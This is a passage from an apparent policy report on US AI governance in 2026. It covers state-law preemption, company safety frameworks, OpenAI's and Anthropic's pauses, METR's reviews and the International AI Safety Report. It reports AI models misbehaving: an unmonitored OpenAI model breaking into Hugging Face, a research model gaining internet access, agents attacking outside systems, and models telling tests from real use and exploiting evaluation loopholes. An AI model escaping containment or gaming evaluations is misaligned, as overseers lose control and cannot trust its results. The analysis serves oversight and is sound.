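The FTC then proposed its policy statement on 1 July, more than three months after Trump's deadline, arguing that federal law impliedly preempts a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. As Sequeira (2026) points out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, Colorado had already repealed the rules at the centre of the proposal. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Even if it does, its argument would be hard to apply to SB 53 and its successors, because they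 do not require developers to change a model's answers.

Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that in August the Justice Department filed a statement of interest in xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on technology that makes fake nude images. This is less formal than intervening, because it lets the government give its opinion without becoming a party.

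There is no publicly known lawsuit against SB 53, the RAISE Act or the Illinois law, from the federal government or from a company.

### The override clauses in the 2026 bills

The Great American AI Act, the June draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still have regulated how people use the models. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) said the draft would "preempt" some laws, such as a California requirement to summarise training data, but "federalize" the three frontier laws. Roll Call pointed out that the draft made no such distinction. Either way, states would have lost their own rules, though their attorneys general could have enforced the federal ones.

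Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called the override a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

The FRONTIER Act, which the same two sponsors introduced in July, has a narrower clause with no expiry date. The clause would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as examples of what the clause targets, which suggests that the word "new" does not protect laws already in force.

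The override clause is in one respect broader than the federal duties that would replace the state laws. The bill's requirements apply only to developers of models above 10^26 operations. But in the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, the override protects anyone who builds or owns an AI model, and it covers reports of "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" of any size. A state might therefore be unable to require the developer of a small but dangerous biological model to report a theft of its weights, even though no federal rule would require the report either.

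In *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure*, ARI acknowledges improvements but still objects to the override and the lack of a whistleblower channel. One supporter, quoted by Capitol Releases, wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. That condition is sensible because the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the minimum requirements for developers' frameworks and could easily miss the deadline.

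On 19 November, after the midterm elections, Trahan's office published a revised summary that changes the clause to "floor preemption". The federal act would override state laws that protect people less than it does and leave more protective ones in force. The sponsors have not released the full text.

A federal floor would be hard to apply because neither the FRONTIER Act nor the state laws are stricter in every respect. The three states require a safety framework only from frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The July version of the FRONTIER Act requires one from those with annual revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years. A start-up with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in spending would have to publish a framework under the federal bill but not under the state laws, while a company with $600 million in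 revenue and $900 million in spending would have to publish one only under the state laws. Unless the final text says whether to compare whole laws or single provisions, courts will have to decide.

The Senate draft by Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar would also have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan, but the senators had published no text by mid-September. The draft probably would have overridden at least the states' catastrophic-risk laws, since it covered the same subject and Cruz had made ending the "patchwork" of state laws one of his conditions.

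### The argument for one national rule

Supporters of preemption usually complain about the cost of complying with many different laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist estimated that preemption would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, including some $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions. Most of the bills CCIA counted have nothing to do with frontier safety, and the three state laws on frontier safety differ only slightly.

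A better argument is that the federal government is more able to do the job. An engineered pandemic or a loss of control would not be confined to one state. Federal agencies have the classified intelligence, the weapons specialists and the power to act abroad, and a company in an emergency should not have to brief three states before reaching someone who can help. Another argument is that if developers follow California's law everywhere, legislators elected by Californians are setting policy for people in Ohio, who cannot vote them out. A federal law would apply to every developer in the country and could include powers that no state has claimed, such as the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders to suspend a model.

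This is a strong case for a federal law, and many state officials accept it. In September 2026, 26 attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to create a comprehensive framework (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*, 2026). But the case for a federal law does not support removing state laws first. The moratorium would have left frontier developers with no duty to publish a safety framework or report incidents, and successful lawsuits would do the same. In June, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", which is a fair test.

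The FRONTIER Act comes much closer to passing that test than the earlier attempts. It would require reports of stolen model weights before anyone is hurt, which the state laws do not. Whether states may go further later is still in dispute. A federal ceiling on state rules gives developers certainty, but if Congress misjudges a danger, as California did when it wrote a definition that did not cover the attack on Hugging Face, only Congress could correct the mistake.

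### How secure the state laws are

The laws are well protected against the president acting alone and reasonably well protected in court. The order suggests arguing that state laws regulate commerce beyond their borders, but in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork that mostly affected farmers in other states. A First Amendment challenge is a more serious threat. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled against part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech. A developer could similarly argue that its assessment of catastrophic risk is an opinion that the state may not force it to publish. California could answer that it only asks companies to describe their own safety practices, which is closer to a product disclosure.

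Congress could still override the state laws, but a broad override has become less likely. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, writes that Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027 and that the midterms may bring a federal standard without ending the mix of differing state laws. Trump could veto a bill that sets only minimum requirements, since his order calls for a national framework that forbids conflicting state laws. The Democratic majorities could refuse to pass that framework. A deadlock would leave the state laws in place.

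The main risk may be that states weaken their own laws. Colorado gave up much of its law without losing in court, and a governor who wants federal grants could press for similar changes elsewhere. Companies have had little reason to sue so far because SB 53 has placed little burden on them. That could change if a state tries to penalise a developer for the first time.

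## Developers' safety frameworks and whether they still bind

State laws make large developers follow their own published safety frameworks, but the companies write these frameworks and can revise them, so the strength of the laws depends partly on what the companies choose to include. Since the end of 2024, the leading developers have added risk reports, outside reviews and rules about misaligned models. But Anthropic has withdrawn its general promise to stop work on a model it cannot make safe, and OpenAI and Google have attached conditions to theirs. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both still halted part of their work.

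### From a test to a decision

A safety framework names a dangerous ability, a test for it and a threshold. It also sets out the safeguards a model above the threshold needs, and who decides whether to go ahead. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed such frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies with a framework, several of which had promised one at the Seoul summit.

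Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 illustrates the procedure. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. One of the abilities Anthropic tested for was significantly helping people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A model with that ability needed the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards.

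In one test, volunteers wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those with Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic had estimated that a fivefold improvement would add significant risk, so this result alone did not put the model over the threshold. But since October 2024, Anthropic's policy had required it to make a positive case that a model was well below a threshold. Anthropic decided it could not make that case for Opus 4 and applied ASL-3 as a precaution.

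Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with classifiers, separate AI systems that read conversations as they happen and block dangerous answers about weapons. It also paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks and limited how fast data could leave the servers holding the model's weights. These measures cost money and sometimes block harmless questions. Two months later OpenAI made a similar decision, treating ChatGPT agent as its first model with "High" biological capability even though it had no definite proof that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

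The case is good evidence that a framework can change how a company releases a model. But eight days before the release, Anthropic changed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protecting the weights from theft by sophisticated insiders. The company explains in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that the main biological danger came from many users sharing a jailbreak, and that few employees could steal a model. This argument is reasonable, but a standard that a company can edit shortly before it has to meet it gives outsiders limited assurance.

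### The promise Anthropic withdrew

In its original policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. The policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the stricter measures are in the second group, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

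Anthropic argues that the danger to the public depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace of development, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most capable models. When announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) also cited a political climate that had turned towards competitiveness and growth. This is the most direct link between Washington's change of framing and a company's decision to loosen its commitments.

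The link explains only part of the change. Before the 2024 election, Anthropic had already reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent protection. The 2026 version of its framework made that exception the default.

Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, still contains two promises to delay, which apply to models able to automate AI research:

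- If Anthropic clearly leads and no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it loses its lead.
- If all the competitors that have or will soon have such models can make that strong argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, which is probably when stopping would be hardest. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases.

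Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, included the withdrawn promise in a list of nine criticisms of Anthropic. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the list with a long reply from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who defended the change as necessary flexibility. Amodei also named costly things the company had done for safety over the same year, including supporting SB 53, filtering biological questions aggressively and delaying Mythos. His reply is persuasive about Anthropic's motives but does less to answer the complaint that a promise that applies only when competitors cooperate will not apply when the public most needs it.

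Anthropic added reporting duties in the same rewrite. It must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering some models that only its staff use, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. If it relies heavily on the argument that competitors are just as dangerous, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report.

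Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress. One goal was to build an internal system that found at least as many serious jailbreaks of its biological and chemical safeguards as all the outside participants in its bounty programme combined. Anthropic reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. The goals give staff a deadline, but Anthropic calls them public goals and not hard commitments.

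### How the other frameworks compare

The rules below come from each company's own document. The versions from Meta, Microsoft and xAI date from 2025.

| Developer and version | When it would stop or hold back | Where the rule gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | If it has a clear lead, or all close competitors have strong safeguards | No promise to delay if a close competitor is careless |
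| OpenAI, April 2025 | No release of a "High" model without adequate safeguards; no further development of a "Critical" one until OpenAI has specified safeguards | OpenAI may lower its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | No release above a critical level until an internal body accepts the safety case | Google's adoption may depend on whether other developers do the same |
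| Meta, February 2025 | Stops development at "critical" risk and withholds release at "high" risk | Risk is critical only if the model would uniquely enable an attack |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Pauses if it cannot sufficiently reduce a risk | Microsoft decides what is sufficient |
| xAI, August 2025 | Releases a model only if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology questions and lies less than half the time on an honesty test | A model that lied 49% of the time would pass |

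OpenAI can use its exception for competitors only if it first confirms that the risk has really changed, announces the adjustment, and keeps its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Meta's use of the word "uniquely" can have a similar effect, because a model does not uniquely enable an attack if another company's model already provides the same help.

xAI's numerical limits are the easiest for an outsider to check, and they show why a precise threshold can still be a poor one. A limit of 50% on lying says very little about whether a model would deceive its operators in a dangerous situation.

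Google has revised its framework most steadily, and Google DeepMind lists four versions between May 2024 and April 2026. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* describes a policy that already covered deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its makers' aims while pursuing others. The third version, which Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) introduced in September, added more kinds of risk, including harmful manipulation of people. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) then raised the security standard for models that could be misused, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the new version an improvement but finds its governance section thin, because the company still relies on its own judgement with little outside accountability.

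Not every change to these frameworks has widened the range of risks they cover. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped treating political persuasion as a danger that could hold back a model, and moved it to other policies. It kept biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself on its list of such dangers.

### Separate documents for regulators

A developer can leave some of its promises out of the framework that state law enforces. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance document for California in December 2025. OpenAI did the same on 28 May 2026, three months after the Midas Project accused it of breaking its main framework. OpenAI (2026) said the new document explains how its practices meet California law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

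OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* keeps the older Preparedness Framework as the company's own approach, which may go beyond what the law requires and define catastrophic risk differently. A company has a sensible reason to separate the two, since lawyers want fixed definitions and compute thresholds and safety staff want to change their tests as models change.

But the separation lets a company put its most ambitious promises in the document hardest to enforce. Calvin complains that Anthropic's compliance framework contains no binding provisions on the models it uses internally. California's attorney general could still act if a company made a materially misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, wherever the statement appeared. Proving that a statement was materially misleading would be harder than showing that a company had broken a clear rule in its official framework.

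### OpenAI stops training

OpenAI paused work twice in 2026. In July, one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face. In August, the company concluded that an unfinished model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company halted about two weeks of reinforcement learning, a training stage that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. It also put its largest planned run on hold and began rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

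Nobody at OpenAI had been monitoring the model that escaped, because the company had underestimated what it could do. The new monitoring samples every token the model processes and aims to alert staff to worrying activity within 30 minutes. It goes beyond a published policy because it requires about 20% more computing power. A run that would have needed 100,000 chips now needs the equivalent of 120,000 to finish in the same time.

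On 1 September OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached a Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI prepared stronger safeguards for the release. The framework therefore led to extra work and some delay, but it did not lead OpenAI to shelve a model permanently.

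The second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This time OpenAI stopped both training and evaluation of its most capable models. During the pause, it published early guidelines on what developers should document before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* borrows the safety case from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where an operator must make a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration, since nobody yet knows how to make them as rigorous for AI.

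Training resumed without live internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out safeguards for research, internal use and public release, with a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Staff can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of ordering a halt. The older framework concentrated on what a model could do once people had access to it. The safeguards before release are a useful addition because the models that caused the summer's incidents had not been released.

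According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI says its eleven-day pause hurt it competitively. Though short, the pause is still the clearest case of a leading developer stopping its most important work over safety. OpenAI paused after a containment failure and has not said that its Preparedness Framework required it to. It did not need approval from anyone outside the company to restart.

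It is also uncertain how well the company had staffed the work. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### The lawsuit over slowing down

Two days before OpenAI's second pause, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development.

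American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce. A company that decides alone to pause has made no agreement, so OpenAI's halts should not break that law. Public statements of the same opinion by several executives are weak evidence of an agreement. The subscribers will probably need to show that the companies communicated about slowing down and expected one another to slow down.

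The case matters for the frameworks because many of their promises now depend on what competitors do. A developer that will stop only if others stop has to find out what the others are doing, and direct talks could produce evidence a plaintiff could use. Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that safety work did not need to wait for one. OpenAI has since proposed capability limits that developers could exceed only after showing that they had adequate safeguards, though it has not said where the first limit should be.

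An agreement on how to test models would be easier to defend in court than an agreement on how fast to build them, since industries often set technical standards together. In November, most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Clear guidance would remove a real obstacle to such agreements and would also remove an excuse for developers to avoid them.

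### What outside reviewers found

Few outsiders can tell whether a company has applied its framework well, because most of the evidence is confidential. Anthropic began sharing some of it in 2025. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed the company's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage that could contribute to a later catastrophe. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot METR ran with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the dangers of AI agents that the companies use internally.

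The October 2026 review is a better test of the newer reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely. It based this on eight claims, including that the models probably could not do much harm covertly, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that Anthropic's monitoring would probably limit the damage if the company was wrong.

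Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined that argument for METR. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They had much less confidence in the alignment training and the safeguards, and judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if it existed.

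The reassurance is temporary because each more capable model weakens the claim that models cannot do serious harm unnoticed. Anthropic will then have to rely on the parts of the argument that persuaded METR least. To Anthropic's credit, the review appeared without redactions, even though the company could have vetoed it.

Anthropic then gave METR closer access. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff would be able to use its internal systems almost as freely as its own risk team, and that the company would have no veto over their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). Three weeks later METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found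 most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but readers cannot check much of the reasoning behind them.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, its people have social ties to AI companies' employees, and Anthropic can cut off METR's access at any time. METR acknowledges the social ties. Anthropic's policy bars formal reviewers who have a financial stake in the company or a close personal relationship with anyone there, but METR still lacks a bank supervisor's power to order changes and can only publish its opinion or withdraw.

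Broader assessments are even less favorable. In the AI Safety Index of December 2025, a panel convened by the Future of Life Institute gave no company more than a C+ overall or more than a D for its plans to control AI that surpasses human abilities. The institute campaigns for much stricter limits on AI, so its choice of criteria reflects that aim, but the index compares several companies, while METR's closest reviews cover only one.

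### Anthropic reaches its own threshold

Anthropic's policy treats the automation of AI research as a separate danger, because it could bring on all the others very quickly. The company considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation plausibly doubles the rate of AI progress and seems likely to speed it up further. Doubling the rate means making two years' normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and three times better algorithms:

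normal year: 3 × 3 = 9 times

year at double the rate: 9 × 9 = 81 times

In July 2026 Anthropic revised the definition to exclude cases where AI tools greatly speed up research but overall progress stays level because other sources of progress have slowed. The cut-off date for models in its August report fell a week later, and Anthropic judged those models to be below the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

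METR published that opinion on 5 November. On 10 November Anthropic told investors in a filing for its planned share offering that it had now met the threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on the models it expected to build, while the system card for its newest model, dated a day earlier, said that model probably had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible, but the difference matters because, under the policy, a model that crosses the threshold triggers a compulsory outside review if the public risk report omits important information. Anthropic has not said that any existing model has crossed it.

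On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei announced the pause in an essay that also proposed legislation with speed limits on AI that improves itself. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still describes halting AI development as infeasible and undesirable.

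The pause goes beyond what the weakened policy clearly required. Holding back a public release protects people from misuse, but does not by itself stop the company from using a new model to do AI research, the danger the threshold describes.

### What keeps the frameworks alive

The frameworks cover more of a model's life cycle than they did at the end of 2024, and companies publish more about how they apply them. The frameworks' central promises are weaker, although state law now gives some of the text legal force. There are four explanations for why the frameworks survived, and they lead to different predictions.

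If conviction is the main cause, companies will keep taking costly steps that nobody requires. OpenAI's September pause and Anthropic's release pause both fit this, but fear of lawsuits after another escape, or a wish to reassure investors before a share offering, could also explain them. Securities law can penalise false statements in a prospectus, so it may be enforcing candour about safety that the frameworks alone did not. Restraint would be stronger evidence of conviction if it came from a company that had no recent incident and was not seeking money from investors.

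If state law is what keeps the frameworks in place, companies should keep what the law requires and trim the rest. The separate compliance documents support this explanation, and so does Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause, which no state had required. But the first frameworks came two years before SB 53, so the law cannot explain why they began. A federal override would test the explanation by showing which companies kept their frameworks once no state could fine them.

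Companies that sign the EU's code of practice agree to have a safety framework and to report regularly to European officials, who were due to gain the power to fine companies in August 2026. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta had a framework anyway, so the code is not the only reason companies have frameworks. If it is an important reason, the signatories' frameworks should improve faster than Meta's, especially in the parts that European officials examine.

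Amodei's preferred explanation is pressure from customers and recruits. He writes that he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This pressure should favour measures that outsiders can see, such as resistance to jailbreaks and protection of business data. It gives companies less reason to watch for sabotage by models that only their own staff use. Anthropic devotes many pages of its risk reports to that problem, so customers are unlikely to be the whole explanation for its work on sabotage.

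The release pause may soon help separate these causes. If Google or OpenAI launches a clearly better model during the pause, Anthropic will lose sales every week it waits, and no law or clause in its own policy clearly requires it to wait. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The framework would be more useful if it specified what evidence would end the pause, since outsiders could then tell whether Anthropic had met its own conditions or simply run out of patience.

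## The International AI Safety Report and the meetings around it

AI companies make most of the judgements about how dangerous their own models are. The International AI Safety Report is the main attempt to give governments a shared account of the evidence, one that does not come from any single company or country. The report has never been binding. It has kept the word "safety" in its title, while most of the institutions around it have dropped the word.

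### How Bengio's panel writes it

Governments commissioned the report at the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs it. The first version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), came out in May and described itself as a step towards a common international understanding of the risks. A full edition followed in January 2025 and a second in February 2026.

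*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how the report is produced. A team of more than 30 people writes the text, and outside specialists comment on early drafts. A combined draft then goes to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups, and an advisory panel whose members are nominated by governments and international organisations. The writers decide which comments to accept. Britain's AI Security Institute supplies part of the secretariat.

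The report makes no policy recommendations, probably because governments with opposite views on regulation can all nominate an expert to check a summary of research, whereas a recommendation would turn the review into a negotiation. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change also avoids prescribing policy, but governments approve its main summaries line by line. No government approves Bengio's text. This keeps diplomats from softening the findings, but it also means that no government has agreed to them.

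### What changed between the editions

The January 2025 edition reported OpenAI's finding that experts preferred its o1 model's plans for producing biological threats to plans by people with PhDs 72% of the time. By October 2025, when Bengio's team issued the first of two short updates, several companies had added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices produce such threats. The 2026 edition lists this among the year's main developments. The tests did not establish that the models would give such help, and the later laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no clear effect.

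The evidence on AI-assisted hacking moved from tests towards real cases. In January 2025 the International AI Safety Report judged that models could manage low- and medium-difficulty cybersecurity tasks, and that state-backed hackers were exploring their use. A year later the report cited analyses by AI companies showing that criminals and government-linked groups were using AI in actual operations.

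The judgement on loss of control changed least. Both editions concluded that existing systems lacked the abilities to escape human control irreversibly, and both recorded wide disagreement about the future. In the second edition, Bengio and colleagues also warned that dangerous abilities could go undetected before release, because it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations.

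The attacks by AI agents on outside systems that summer made the warning look well founded, but they did not refute the judgement, because the agents' developers regained control.

Safeguards improved from a low base. The first edition found that attackers could get round them without much effort. The second update, in November 2025, reported that skilled attackers still got past the defences of leading models about half the time when given ten attempts. By February 2026, the report said that 12 companies had published or updated a safety framework during 2025 and that a few jurisdictions were turning some of these practices into law. According to the summary in heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the report concluded that existing safety practices were failing to keep up.

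Much of this evidence comes from the companies whose products it concerns. Bengio's writers can weigh it and compare it with academic work, but they have no right to see a model or an incident log. If developers disclosed less, the report would get worse, however independent its writers were. The American testing centre has halted its public reports on models, which also weakens the report, because official tests are one of the few checks on what companies publish.

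The 2026 edition is also narrower. It leaves out bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, which the first edition covered, and concentrates on what it calls emerging risks at the frontier. This resembles the American turn towards a short list of severe dangers, but the report's stated reason is to complement a new United Nations scientific panel on AI. It keeps a full chapter on loss of control.

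An annual report quickly goes out of date in this field, so the two updates in 2025 were sensible. The February 2026 edition estimated that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person half an hour. Within a few months, Anthropic's Mythos was finding software flaws well enough that the White House changed its policy.

### Which governments backed it

Thirty countries, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the European Union and the United Nations nominated experts for the panel behind the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The United States backed that edition but declined to back the next one, as Bengio confirmed when the later edition was published.

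The 2026 edition's list names 29 countries, including China, India, Britain, France and Japan, but not the United States. Its forewords refer to "over 30 countries and intergovernmental organisations", a total that depends on counting the OECD, the EU and the UN. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the notice on Bengio's website (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), gives the figure of 29 nations separately.

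A government has to do very little to back the report. Its nominee gives technical comments, and the report states that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of any supporting government. The American refusal therefore mattered more as a signal than as a loss of expertise. Researchers at Stanford, Harvard and MIT still helped write the 2026 edition, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed it. But the process lost an official in Washington with a reason to read the drafts.

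### Safety, action, impact

The International AI Safety Report kept "safety" in its title after the summits dropped the word from theirs. The Bletchley meeting was called the AI Safety Summit, but the name of the Seoul meeting in May 2024, where companies promised to publish safety frameworks, did not include "safety". Paris hosted an AI Action Summit in February 2025, where JD Vance rejected "hand-wringing about safety", and Delhi hosted the AI Impact Summit a year later. India's technology minister still contributed a foreword to the report's second edition, which the organisers planned to showcase at the Delhi summit.

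About 60 countries, including China, India and Japan, signed the Paris summit's statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, according to eWeek. The United States and Britain refused. A British spokesperson said the country would only sign up to initiatives in its national interest. Britain kept paying for staff to run the safety report, so its refusal to sign one declaration is poor evidence that it abandoned AI safety. The United States showed more of a pattern of refusal. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes a sharper break later in 2025, when the United States made an opposing statement at the UN Security Council.

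The network of government testing institutes also dropped "safety" from its name. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name is a fair description of the institutes' joint work, which is mostly comparing testing methods. Neither name makes clear whether they test for misbehaviour as well as misuse.

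International meetings on AI have also become more frequent. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes about six weeks in which G7 leaders met AI executives at Évian in France and all 193 UN members gathered in Geneva, where the new UN panel's first report informed the discussion. Governments now have two international scientific reports on AI and can cite either one as a reason to ignore the other.

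### The Paris Call of November 2026

President Emmanuel Macron returned to the word "safety" on 9 November 2026, when he hosted about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which is separate from the 2025 Paris summit statement.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) gave the first list of signatories: six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Bengio's research organisation LawZero was among the civil society supporters. The next day, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Its list of nine companies no longer included the Japanese developer Sakana AI.

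The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussion (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer is listed among the signatories or the non-signatories. So the declaration covers two of the leading developers but neither of the governments with the most power over frontier AI.

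The text is more specific than a typical summit statement:

- Developers will disclose their models' abilities and known risks, and support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".
- They will be able to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use.
- Signatories will publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and create a public repository for them.
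- Governments will offer confidential channels for whistleblowers, and all parties will work on sharing early warnings of serious incidents.

The second promise responds directly to the year's incidents, which began inside companies. It can't apply to models whose weights anyone can download. The developers only "acknowledge" the risk that people will remove such a model's safeguards.

The declaration covers loss of control and misalignment as well as weapons and hacking, so it includes more of the original safety agenda than Executive Order 14409. But it sets no deadlines. It also commits signatories to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, which adds nothing where no such standards exist. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Call lacks force, and Stanciuc notes that it contains no shared limits on risk. A public repository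 of comparable test results by late 2027 would be good evidence that the signatories took their commitments seriously.

### The US–China channel for AI incidents

The United States and China, the two governments missing from the Paris Call, had made a smaller arrangement. After Trump received Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a direct channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House wrote "SI", for super intelligence, where China's State Council wrote "AI".

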